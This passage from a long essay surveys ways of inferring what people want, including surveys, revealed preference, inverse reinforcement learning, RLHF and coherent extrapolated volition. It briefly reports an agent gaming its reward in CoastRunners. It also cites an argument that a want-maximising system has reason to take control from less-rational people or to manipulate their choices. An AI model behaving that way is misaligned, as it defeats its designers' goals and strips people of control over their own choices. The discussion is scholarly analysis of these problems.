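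On this view, the misreporting arithmetic doesn't apply to a referendum. When a choir votes 18 to 12 to rehearse on Thursday, there is no further fact about how many singers really willed it that could make the 18 wrong. A singer who voted for Thursday but would rather stay at home still counts among the 18. The view is also politically attractive, because a government that may declare its citizens mistaken about their own votes can ignore any vote it dislikes.

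The case for taking people at their word is strongest for ballots and orders, and much weaker for opinion polls. A diner who orders soup gets it because he asked for it, and both he and the waiter understand this. Someone who answers a poll has usually been promised that her answer will have no consequences for her, so it is hard to see what she has decided. Schuman's refusal to treat a poll percentage as an unofficial referendum fits this difference.

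Even a vote doesn't always settle what the voter wants. People regret votes, sometimes within a day, and say they never wanted what they voted for, and they can be right. The resident who wanted street lamps but thought she wanted more police could vote for a patrol car and be no happier when it came. Her vote was still valid, and it gave the council good authority to send the car. Rousseau went further and held that a citizen voting on a law gives his opinion about what the general will is, so he can be mistaken.

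If we treat answers as acts of will, we cannot call them inaccurate, because they no longer describe the people who give them. They record decisions, as a ballot does. A council that wanted to know whether its older residents were lonely could not find out by holding a vote.

### Weighing 126 aspects of life

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, rely heavily on people's answers. They asked people to make imaginary choices to find out how much weight people give to different parts of life, including many that nobody can buy, such as family happiness. According to *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), an attraction of this method is that researchers aren't limited to the choices that life happens to offer.

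The 126 aspects in the study range from "your children's health" to "you being a winner in life". The team drew them from a list of 2,152, according to slides that Benjamin and colleagues presented in January 2024. A respondent first rated each aspect of her life over the past year from 0 to 100. She then made a series of choices, each between two small changes to those ratings. One choice might be between raising her family's happiness from 58 to 62 and having her traditions honoured a little more. The size of each change was random, from 1 to 8 points, and about half of the choices were between two losses. She could tick a box to say that a decision made no sense.

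Varying the sizes turns choices into weights. Suppose a point of family happiness is worth three times as much to her as a point of honoured traditions. She should then be torn between 2 points of happiness and 6 points of traditions. Because people are inconsistent, the model predicts only the probability that she picks option A over option B:

P(A) = Φ[(ln *M*ₐ − ln *M*ᵦ + ln(Δₐ/Δᵦ)) / σ]

Here *M* is the value to her of one more point of an aspect, which economists call its marginal utility, and Δ is the size of the change on offer. σ measures how erratic her choices are, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If both changes are the same size, she picks family happiness 86% of the time when σ is 1 and 71% of the time when σ is 2. The researchers estimated all the weights together and let each person's differ, so people who chose more consistently had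 more influence on the averages.

Benjamin and colleagues reported 3,358 respondents and over a million choices in their May 2025 abstract, but even then their estimates came from 896 people who had completed enough of the follow-up surveys. In the latest version, they describe the study as one of 896 online respondents and over half a million choices, or about 640 each. The respondents weren't a random sample of Americans. They came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and were more likely than Americans generally to be under 50 and to have finished college.

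They cared most about family, money and health. In the May 2025 estimates, parents valued a one-point improvement in their children's health 67 times as much as a one-point improvement in an average aspect. Satisfaction with life, which many surveys use as a summary of how people are doing, had only about twice the average weight. Status ranked near the bottom. Weights differed a good deal between individuals, but the averages were much the same for men and women, rich and poor, and graduates and non-graduates.

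To check the estimates, the team later asked people from the same survey pool to rate the aspects directly. The estimated weights had a correlation of 0.84 with ratings of how important an aspect was, 0.87 with ratings of how eager people were for a little more of it, and 0.93 with ratings of how much else they would give up for it (1 would be a perfect straight-line match). Most of the choices dated from 2022, and the ratings from late 2024 and early 2025. If people had invented their answers on the day, the averages would be very unlikely to agree so closely two years later.

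Agreement between two kinds of answer is still weak evidence about unnoticed wants. "You not being lonely" was one of 16 aspects that every follow-up survey repeated. The widower would rate himself at 85 for it, choose to improve something else, and later rate company as unimportant, so his answers would agree perfectly. Benjamin and colleagues accept that stated preferences may differ from true ones, partly because people may be unable to imagine some changes fully, and they call for tests against real choices. They do cite one encouraging comparison, by Lusk and Schroeder, who found in 2004 that when no money changed hands, people choosing between steaks overstated the total they would pay but not how much more they would pay for a better steak.

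The team also worried that respondents were trying to look good. They asked which aspects people would downplay wanting for fear of looking bad, and the answers accounted for 15% of the variation in the log weights. Removing that part barely changed the ranking. The latest version gives a range of estimates, from uncorrected answers to answers corrected for this bias, perhaps too heavily. This doesn't help with the widower, because he isn't trying to look good.

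The instructions cause a different problem for anyone looking for a collective will in these results. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Web Appendix for “What Do People Want?”*, reproduce what respondents read before choosing between public aspects such as trust in the nation. The survey told them to think only of themselves and their loved ones. To make this clear, it asked them to imagine moving to one of two copies of Earth, both of which would carry on unchanged for everyone else whatever they chose. The May 2025 version takes the modest weights on national public goods as a sign that altruism counts for less when people face trade-offs. But respondents who followed the instructions had set altruism aside for those choices. Much like the resident whose form didn't mention the hospital bus, a woman who badly wants fair courts for other people's sake had no way to express that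 want.

### The will matrix

Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want governments, companies and powerful AI systems to act on the will of humanity, so they need a definition of will and a way to detect it. They start from Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's will as the last appetite or aversion before acting. They extend this to a person's complete set of final deliberate judgments across all possible futures, which would determine what she voluntarily did in every scenario. They define the will of humanity as everyone's wills together, including the parts on which people disagree, and leave open how to combine those parts into a decision.

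This definition is extremely dispositional, because nobody has judged all possible futures or ever will. In Audi's terms, what Konya and colleagues call a person's will consists mostly of dispositions to form judgments rather than wants she already has. The widower's want for company may not belong to his will at all, since on due consideration he turns the lunch club down.

One proposal is to store people's will on a computer as a matrix. Each row represents a person and each column represents an item, such as "Make tiramisu widely available" or a video of a redesigned city. The entry *w*ᵢⱼ records how well item *j* fits the will of person *i* at a given time. If *m*ⱼₖ records how far item *j* fits a possible future *k*, that future's score for person *i* is the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ*m*ⱼₖ over all items.

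Suppose a resident's entries are 0.8 for a lunch club and 0.5 for a hospital bus. One plan provides the club and no bus, and scores 0.8. Another provides the bus and half as many lunches, and scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. Then somebody adds a column for "a weekly lunch for older residents", which describes the same club, and she gives it 0.8 too. The first plan rises to 1.6 and the second only to 1.3, so the ranking reverses although her wants haven't changed. Anyone using the matrix has to remove such duplicates. The sum also can't represent a want for the bus or the club but not both, unless somebody adds a column for the combination.

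Filling in the matrix requires people to act. Konya and colleagues hold that only deliberate, voluntary actions reveal will, and only when everyone understands what those actions will change. For example, people might press one button to raise the chance of an item coming about, another to lower it and a third to leave it unchanged. Elections qualify, and so can online consultations, such as Taiwan's use of the tool Polis in setting policy on ride-sharing, but mindless swiping through a social network doesn't. This design rule applies the view that answers are acts of will, and it would exclude most opinion polls.

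Konya and colleagues imagine every human contributing one item and spending ten seconds on each judgment. If all of humanity did nothing else for a year, it would fill 0.04% of the matrix, and finishing would take more than 30 lifetimes. They conclude that the full will of humanity probably can't be known. They mention one possible exception. If the entries follow a limited number of underlying patterns, a finite number of answers could in theory determine all the rest.

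Software can estimate missing entries by collaborative filtering, the technique that online shops use to recommend products. In a crude version, the council finds 100 residents who want card evenings and don't want a quiz night. It has asked 90 of them about a lunch club, and 72 said yes, so it gives the other ten an entry of 0.8. Large language models can also produce items that nobody has answered. If a person agrees that dogs are man's best friend and that people's friends should not be harmed, a system could infer that she would also agree that dogs should not be harmed.

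The estimates predict people's responses, so they may not capture the final judgments that the definition is about. If people similar to the widower also turn down lunch clubs out of dread, the software will learn to predict refusal, and any errors in the answers it learned from will carry over into the entries it fills in. A ten-second click may also differ from what the same person would conclude after a week's thought, and the click doesn't show whether the judgment is final.

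Giving answers real consequences creates another gap between what people say and what they want. A resident who most wants the hospital bus, but thinks it can't win, may vote for the park toilets to keep out the bypass. Her vote is deliberate and voluntary, and she understands exactly what it will do, but it doesn't show her first choice.

The definition is inconsistent about how much will a person has. Konya and colleagues also say that a preference counts as will only if it is strong enough to overcome the effort of acting on it, so technology that makes acting easier expands human will. By that standard, a town that replaces postal ballots with a phone app gives its residents more will, even if they want nothing new.

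Some of the predictions can be tested. A researcher could test how well the software predicts answers by hiding a few of each person's answers and checking whether it recovers them. For a stricter test, she could give people time to think about items they had never seen and compare their conclusions with the software's predictions. The stricter test would work for lunch clubs but not for futures that nobody has yet imagined, which make up nearly all of what the definition covers, because she would have no conclusions to compare with the predictions.

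## Inferring wants from choices, in economics and in AI alignment

People's actions can reveal dispositional wants they haven't noticed. The widower who denies wanting company brightens whenever a neighbour calls, so a researcher who watched him for a month might learn more about what he wants than one who sent him a form. Acting on a want also means giving something up. A resident can easily tick "yes" to a lunch club, but attending takes up her afternoon every Tuesday. Economists have long preferred choices to answers as evidence of what people want, and many computer scientists who want AI systems to act on people's wants have adopted the same approach.

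### From Samuelson to Sen

Economists once explained what people bought by the pleasure they got from it, which nobody could observe. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson tried to do without such hidden quantities by starting from choices. He assumed only that somebody who picks one batch of goods over another does not also pick the second over the first. Economists now call this rule the weak axiom of revealed preference.

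Suppose Nora has £12 to spend on tea and coffee. Tea costs £2 a packet and coffee £3, and she buys three packets of tea and two of coffee. One packet of tea and three of coffee would have cost only £11, so she has passed over a batch she could afford. The next week she has £13, tea costs £1 and coffee costs £4. If she now buys one packet of tea and three of coffee, she breaks the rule, because her old batch would have cost only £11.

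Samuelson showed that the standard analysis of consumer demand needed only this restriction. The philosopher Francesco Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, distinguishes two readings of the project. On the radical reading, preferences are nothing more than behaviour. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* similarly describes revealed preference theory as treating choice as basic and a preference ordering as merely a formal representation of it. On the moderate reading, preferences are distinct from choices, which are evidence of them. Samuelson may never have held the radical view. Ivan Moscati's *Not a behaviorist* argues that Samuelson's image as a committed behaviourist is misleading, and that he accepted preference rankings as the basis of choice theory from about the middle of 1938.

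The economist Amartya Sen criticised the theory in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). One of his arguments, as *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* explains it, is that a choice can "reveal" a preference only if there is some inner state to reveal, and that the choice may not reveal it. For example, a collector at a market stall may walk away from the vase he wants most, hoping that the seller will call him back with a lower price. Anyone who inferred his preference from that choice would wrongly conclude that he preferred to leave without the vase.

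Sen later argued, in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), that an observer can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. For example, a guest may decline the last biscuit on a plate but take one when there are two. Going by the choices alone, she prefers nothing to a biscuit and then a biscuit to nothing. The conflict disappears once the observer knows that she thinks it rude to take the last one. So the observer can apply Samuelson's rule only after making a judgement about the guest's mind, namely how she herself would describe her options.

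Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, finds that modern versions of the theory partly escape these objections. He argues that Sen's criticism still matters outside consumer choice and markets, because the modern theory can hardly accommodate people who haven't ranked all their options, or agents at more than one level. Both are common when the question is what a whole people wants. For example, many residents of a town have never compared a bypass with a lunch club, and the town is an agent at a different level from its residents.

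Honest, well-informed choices can also conceal a want. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, discusses an example from the philosopher Daniel Hausman in which Jill would like wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. Fanciullo calls a preference "genuine" if it reflects only what attracts or repels a person, and "behavioural" if it reflects everything that moves them to act, including promises. Jill has a genuine preference for wine and, all things considered, a behavioural preference for water, but her choice reveals only the second. Likewise, a council that counted visitors to the park would miss the woman who wants to go but stays at home to look after her mother.

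### What the chooser believed

Guala's main objection to the radical reading is that people with opposite preferences can make the same choice if their beliefs differ. For example, Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes that both are open, and goes there too.

An observer who knew Tony's beliefs could work out his preferences from his behaviour, but to work out his beliefs, she would need to know his preferences. If she knew he loved Vesuvio, for example, his going elsewhere would suggest that he thought it was closed. Since she needs each to infer the other, she can't work out either from his behaviour alone.

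Guala concludes that preferences are "belief-dependent dispositions", a phrase he takes from Hausman. Tony's preference for Vesuvio is a disposition to go there given certain beliefs, such as what is open and what it costs. This account fits the dispositional view of wants, and it explains why the shopper's forgetting to buy cheese was poor evidence about whether he wanted it. It also leaves open what produces the behaviour. After a pepperoni pizza made Tony ill, he refused pepperoni once from a gut feeling, once after remembering the illness and thinking it over, and once out of habit. Guala counts all three refusals as showing the same preference.

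Whatever produces the behaviour need not even be in one person's mind. Vince's family spends half its holidays in the mountains, which Vince prefers, and half by the sea, which Margie prefers. Neither of them has a preference for an equal split. The family's preference for one comes from a rule it adopted to keep everybody happy. On Guala's account, a group can therefore have preferences that none of its members holds, and an observer could infer them from what the group does. This fits the reading of a collective will as something a group wills as a body.

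Even someone who knows a person's beliefs can misread her choice. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine Nate and Kate, who both think a fashionable restaurant is more than twice as good as a mediocre one and that they have a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, but Kate books the mediocre one because she would rather be safe. If the restaurants are worth 10 and 4 to both of them, trying the fashionable one is worth 5 on average. A researcher who assumed that Kate picks the option with the highest average value would conclude that she values the fashionable restaurant at less than 8. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead say Kate values reliability itself. Either way, the researcher has to assume something about how Kate's wants lead to her choices.

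### Inverse reinforcement learning and noisy choice

AI researchers met the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a programmer writes a reward function that scores each action in each situation, and a software agent learns by trial and error to score highly. It is hard to write a function that captures what the programmer wants. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent got a high score by going in circles and crashing, and never finished the course. Perhaps software can instead infer what people want by watching them.

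Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for inferring wants from behaviour in 2000, under the name inverse reinforcement learning. These algorithms search for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour, but many functions fit. For instance, a function that scores every action zero is compatible with whatever the person does, because it makes no action better than any other. The early method therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

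That works if people act optimally, which they don't. Researchers now usually assume that people choose noisily, taking the better option more often than the worse one but not always. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this practice back to revealed preference. In the most common version, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). With two options, A and B, this becomes

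P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β*d*)),

where *d* is the value of A minus the value of B, and β measures how reliably the person chooses by value. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always choosing the better option.

Suppose a woman chooses to go to a lunch club rather than stay at home about 73% of the time. Some very different women would choose the club just as often.

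| What she is like | β | *d* | β*d* | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers the club and chooses fairly reliably | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Strongly prefers the club but chooses erratically | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Prefers staying at home and tends to choose against her own preference | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.73 |

Only the product β*d* affects her behaviour, so watching her make the same choice a thousand times would give a very precise estimate of β*d* but leave the strength and direction of her want unknown. The usual model rules out the last row by assuming that β isn't negative. That assumption is reasonable for most people, but it isn't inferred from her choices.

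A researcher can learn more by adding money. Suppose that paying the resident £1 to attend raises her chance of going from 73% to 88%. In the model, the pound has raised β*d* from 1 to 2. It adds as much as the club's original advantage, so she values the club £1 more than staying at home. The random sizes of the changes in Benjamin and colleagues' survey served a similar purpose. But this method measures the strength of her preference in pounds, and a pound may matter far more to one resident than to another. The same choices also fit a woman who dislikes both the money and the club and tends to pick what she dislikes. To rule this out, the researcher has to assume that people want money.

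### Why watching more does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty is general. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every possible situation. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including every bias and mistake. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if feeding the reward function into the planner produces exactly that behaviour.

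They prove that every reward function belongs to some compatible pair. The proof takes one line: choose a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed behaviour. Suppose the widower would refuse any invitation he received. All of these accounts predict every refusal:

- He wants solitude and acts sensibly.
- He wants company, but his dread of being a burden makes him refuse.
- He wants nothing, and just behaves as he does.
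- In each situation he wants only to do the thing he then does.
- He hates solitude and always does whatever serves his wants worst.

An assistant that acted on the wrong account could do him great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that measures this harm as regret, the gap between the best result available and the result the assistant achieves. Whatever the assistant does, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward function. Without an assumption about the planner, the observer can't rule that function out.

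Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory, as scientists usually do when several fit the same data, won't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair, a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward function is a short extra step, and for any compatible pair it yields the person's behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The account on which the widower wants nothing is close to that minimum, because it needs only a program for his behaviour and a few more lines. Adding two minus signs, one to the reward function and one to the planner, turns the account on which he sensibly wants solitude into the one on which he perversely hates it.

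They argue that a sensible account of a real person will be longer because it has to describe that person's irrationality in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from participants' social security numbers affected how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would need to include the size of each such effect. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and between people, and one person's judgement can change after hearing an argument, so behaviour alone doesn't determine what counts as irrational.

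Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last part as a conjecture, supported mostly by informal argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could devise a language in which the correct account of the widower was a single character. Their results hold for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. The result about direction is better supported than the conjecture, because two minus signs add almost nothing to a program's length in any ordinary language. Even if the sensible account turned out to be short, simplicity would hardly separate it from its opposite.

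The observer therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about what a third person wants and where he is going wrong. Even a weak assumption, such as that the widower does better than chance at getting what he wants, rules out the account on which he always chooses what he wants least.

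Stronger assumptions give more precise answers but can be wrong. If dread makes the widower mistakenly refuse nineteen invitations in twenty, fitting the noisy-choice model with β fixed at 1 gives him a strong preference for solitude, with company valued 2.9 lower. Owain Evans and colleagues instead built particular biases into the model, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and estimated them together with the person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that any list of biases may leave out an important one. Economists also make progress by restricting the kinds of people they consider. Salonia, in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, studies people whose beliefs directly affect their well-being, as when a patient avoids a medical test. He shows that their choices among menus of later options identify their beliefs, their preferences and how they revise their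 beliefs, but only if they satisfy his axioms.

Another approach is to look at how the person decides. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, and she calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning pair. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading the code could see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. With a human Alice, they would first have to find out which processes in her brain represent cards and which represent Bob.

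### Options nobody picks because nobody knows of them

Choices are especially misleading about options the chooser has overlooked. Suppose the council runs a minibus to the hospital, but a woman who has never heard of it takes taxis instead. In the records, she looks the same as someone who knows about the minibus and can't stand it, and the more taxi rides the council counts, the stronger her dislike appears.

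Occasional forgetting has a milder effect. Suppose she would choose the minibus 73% of the time when she thinks of both options, but she thinks of the minibus on only 30% of her trips. She then takes it on about 22% of her trips (0.3 × 0.73). An observer who assumes that she always considers both will estimate β*d* at about −1.3, when it is really 1, and conclude that she prefers taxis. She would take the minibus on most trips only if she remembered it on more than 68% of them.

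Unlike Tony, who had a false belief about Vesuvio, she has no belief about the minibus at all, so an observer who listed everything she believed wouldn't find the problem. Telling her about the minibus would help, but it would also change her, because she would then want to take it. She has wanted a cheap way to get to the hospital for years, but her taxi rides are not evidence of that want or of the one she would form.

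### Training on human comparisons

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies from a language model and pick the better one. Software fits a reward function to their picks, typically using the noisy-choice formula, and the developers then train the model to produce replies that score highly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these comparisons are stated preferences. The person is answering the question "which is better?", but the formula treats the answer as a choice based on how much the person values each reply, with some noise.

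The method therefore has trouble separating what raters want from how they judge. Suppose hurried raters tend to pick the longer reply because it looks more thorough. If the developers fix β and attribute everything else to value, the reward function will score replies higher for being longer, and more comparisons from hurried raters will only make it do so more precisely.

In comparison data, a rater who doesn't spot a false statement looks the same as one who doesn't mind it. Raters can also pick only from the replies on their screen, so a third reply they would have much preferred has no effect on the reward function.

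A system that learns from people's choices may also change them. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then counts the resulting purchases as evidence that they like the product. In their terms, a system overrides someone's wants when it puts him in a situation where his own behaviour serves those wants badly. In their model, a system that tries to satisfy a person's wants as fully as possible has a reason to take control from him whenever he is less than fully rational, because it can choose his actions better than he can.

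### The state-or-show experiment

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, directly compared what people say they want with what they choose. They recruited American adults online between February and April 2026 and analysed the results of 267 of them. Each participant first made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, with the probabilities and prizes shown. They then wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them, and could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Finally, they made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs.

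The researchers gave one copy of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's first 13 choices and gave another copy the written instructions. Each copy then predicted the participant's new choices. Participants had reason to take every stage seriously, because their bonus could depend on their own new choices or on either copy's predictions.

The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the instructions 71%, a small but statistically significant gap. With no information about the participant, the model was right 65% of the time, so choices improved its predictions by 9 points and instructions by only 6. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions, provided that they came from the more difficult questions. Two choices from easy questions, where nearly everyone agrees, raised accuracy only to 68%.

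Ellis and Huang then asked Claude to write instructions from each participant's 13 choices. Predictions based on these instructions were right 73% of the time, statistically no different from predictions based on the choices themselves. So the information can be put into words, but the participants had difficulty doing so. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, and the participants' averaged 239. When the researchers repeated the study with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but that model's instructions did no better than those written by people.

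The results varied widely between participants. Choices worked better for 46% of them, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had the greatest advantage among people who departed most from the standard theory of rational choice. Such a person might prefer a guaranteed sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but then prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. According to the theory, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change the preference. Each reversal like this was associated with a 4.1-point drop in accuracy for predictions from instructions, compared with 2.6 points for predictions from choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe.

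Participants were also poor at judging whether an agent acting for them should use their choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate method, which is not significantly better than chance. Imas and colleagues (2025), whom Ellis and Huang cite, found that people differ substantially in how well they can state their preferences, and that these differences affect the outcomes when AI agents act for them.

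The test does favour choices in one respect, because success meant predicting a later choice. If a participant made the same mistake in both rounds, the copy given her choices got credit for reproducing it, and instructions that correctly described what she wanted would have counted as wrong. This may not matter much with simple lotteries and real money, but it would matter a great deal for the widower. A model given a list of his past refusals would predict his next one almost perfectly. The design also removed the problem of the unknown minibus by showing participants every option in full. Ellis and Huang leave to future research the cases in which stated and revealed preferences differ, for example because people want to look good.

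### How far the parallel with questionnaires goes

Questionnaires and records of choices both show what a person did, and the researcher must assume how that relates to what the person wants. More data of the same kind can't test that assumption. The misreporting formula has a counterpart to the woman who chooses against her own preference. The council's 40% could also come from an implausible town where 40% of people want a lunch club, but nine in ten of them deny it and six in ten of the others claim to want one.

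Strictly, Armstrong and Mindermann's result covers questionnaires too, because answering a question is a kind of behavior. An observer who knew how the widower would answer every possible question would still have to assume something about how his answers relate to his wants. But the assumption that people usually mean what they say is modest, and it makes some hard problems easy. A friend who asks Tony why he isn't at Vesuvio will hear that it's closed, and so escapes Guala's circle. A questionnaire can also describe the minibus to people who have never heard of it, which an observer who only watches them take taxis can't do.

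When people haven't noticed a want, their conduct is better evidence of it than what they say, but only if the observer records the right conduct. The widower's want shows in his face when a neighbour visits, but a council or company would probably have records of his shopping and his replies to invitations, which don't show it.

Choices are weakest as evidence of what people want together. In another of Guala's examples, Tony and Vince both give nothing towards their neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony believes that nobody else will give and is sorry that there will be no fair, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. If everyone on the street were like Tony, they would all want the fair but nobody would pay for it, and a researcher who looked only at donations would conclude that nobody wanted one. The researcher could correct this mistake by using a questionnaire to ask residents whether they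 would like a fair.

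## Asking what people would want if they knew more

People's answers and choices both depend on what they know. A woman who takes taxis to the hospital because she has never heard of the minibus won't ask for it on a questionnaire or board it. Several philosophers have therefore proposed going beyond both kinds of evidence and considering people's idealised wants, meaning what they would want under better conditions.

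*Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb 1995) gives some simple cases. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it holds poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who dreams of becoming a lifeguard becomes less keen when he hears that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case the later want seems better than the earlier one, apparently because of the new information. It is difficult to say which conditions are better in general, and what exactly the person has to want under them.

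### Brandt, Railton and Lewis

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tested wants one at a time by imagining a person bringing the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at suitable moments. A fact is relevant if thinking about it would affect the want. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and it excludes praise, scolding and appeals to values. A want is rational if it would survive the process or if the process would produce it, and irrational if the process would extinguish it.

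Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him when he was four. By Brandt's definition, his aversion is irrational if it would fade as he dwelt on how rarely dogs bite, and rational if it would persist whatever he pictured. Brandt accepted that an aversion could therefore be rational however silly it looks.

A second difficulty is that informing people can change what they need. A visitor lost in a city wants a map. She would no longer want one if she knew every street, but a map would still be good for her as she is. Peter Railton dealt with this by treating the informed self as an adviser. In "Facts and Values" (1986), a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want or pursue if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Elsewhere Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not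 knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

In *Dispositional theories of value*, a reprint of a 1989 paper, David Lewis (2009) defines value in general. He holds that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. He takes valuing a thing to mean desiring to desire it, and the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. An addict who desires his daze but wishes he didn't does not value it.

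The three definitions can lead to different conclusions about the widower who turns down the lunch club. Brandt would ask whether his wish to stay at home would survive vivid attention to the facts, including how glad his neighbours are to see him. Railton would ask whether a fully informed version of him would want him to go despite his dread. Lewis would ask whether he and people like him would want to want the lunches if they imagined them as fully as they could. His wish to stay at home might survive Brandt's test even though his fully informed self would want him to go.

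These philosophers were defining rational desire, a person's good, and value, so none of them needed to claim that the widower already wants company. Anyone who uses their definitions to find out what a people wants must also claim that the idealised want is the one that counts.

### Extrapolating the wishes of humankind

The best-known version in AI research comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which asks what an extremely powerful AI should do if its builders could make it do any particular thing. Yudkowsky starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in Yudkowsky's terms his volition is for box B, and handing him box A doesn't really help him.

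The AI would extend this reasoning to everyone by modeling people's minds and predicting what they would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. Yudkowsky includes growing up together because people form their wishes in company, and he doesn't want the AI to predict what someone would decide alone. The AI would leave out any desire that a person would not want it to take into account.

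This filter can exclude a real want that its owner hasn't noticed. Suppose Fred has a repressed desire to murder Steve, but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky would not count murdering Steve on Fred's behalf as helping Fred. The procedure can also include an objection that someone has never formed. Suppose instead that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who doesn't know what a paperclip is. Yudkowsky says Fred would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips. Until someone explains paperclips to him, Fred has only a disposition to form that aversion, though he presumably has a dispositional want to go on living, which the paperclips would thwart.

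How far the AI should act on wishes that people would not now report depends partly on what Yudkowsky calls their distance. At short distance, a person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish if somebody explained it. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. At long distance, she could not understand it as she is now. The widower's want for company is at short distance if a friend could get him to see it in one conversation, and at medium distance if that would take a year.

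As people's future selves become more remote from who they are now, what those selves would want weakens faster as a reason to do something than as a reason to prevent something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's remote future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

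He gives human helpers a stricter rule. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept Fred's answer, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He doesn't extend the rule to a machine powerful enough to grant a wish that would kill the person making it, which leaves his proposal open to an objection about coercion.

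Agreement between people matters because the AI would produce one result for everyone. Where their predicted wishes diverge, it is supposed to leave options open and wait for people to decide. It would consider the strength and clarity of wishes as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a slight and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky expects more agreement than there is today because some disputes rest on factual mistakes, and because hatreds cancel out. The wishes of Israelis who hate Palestinians conflict with those of Palestinians who hate Israelis, whereas the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, add up.

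More information would settle a dispute about which box holds the diamond, but it is much less clear that it would settle disputes between people who want different things for their own sake. The point about hatred shows only that hostile wishes may fail to produce agreement. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this failure to converge a recurring problem for theories such as Lewis's. If a thing is valuable because it is disposed to produce a certain response in us, the theory must account for cases where only some of us respond that way. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may not want anything coherent, and says the AI should then fail visibly and safely instead of forcing an answer.

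Two days after writing the essay, he noticed that he had confused a procedure for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant world to live in. He moved his rules about agreement and influence, including the stronger "no", towards the second category, so they are more tentative than they first appear. He meant the procedure only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he described it as far out of reach for a first attempt at building highly capable AI.

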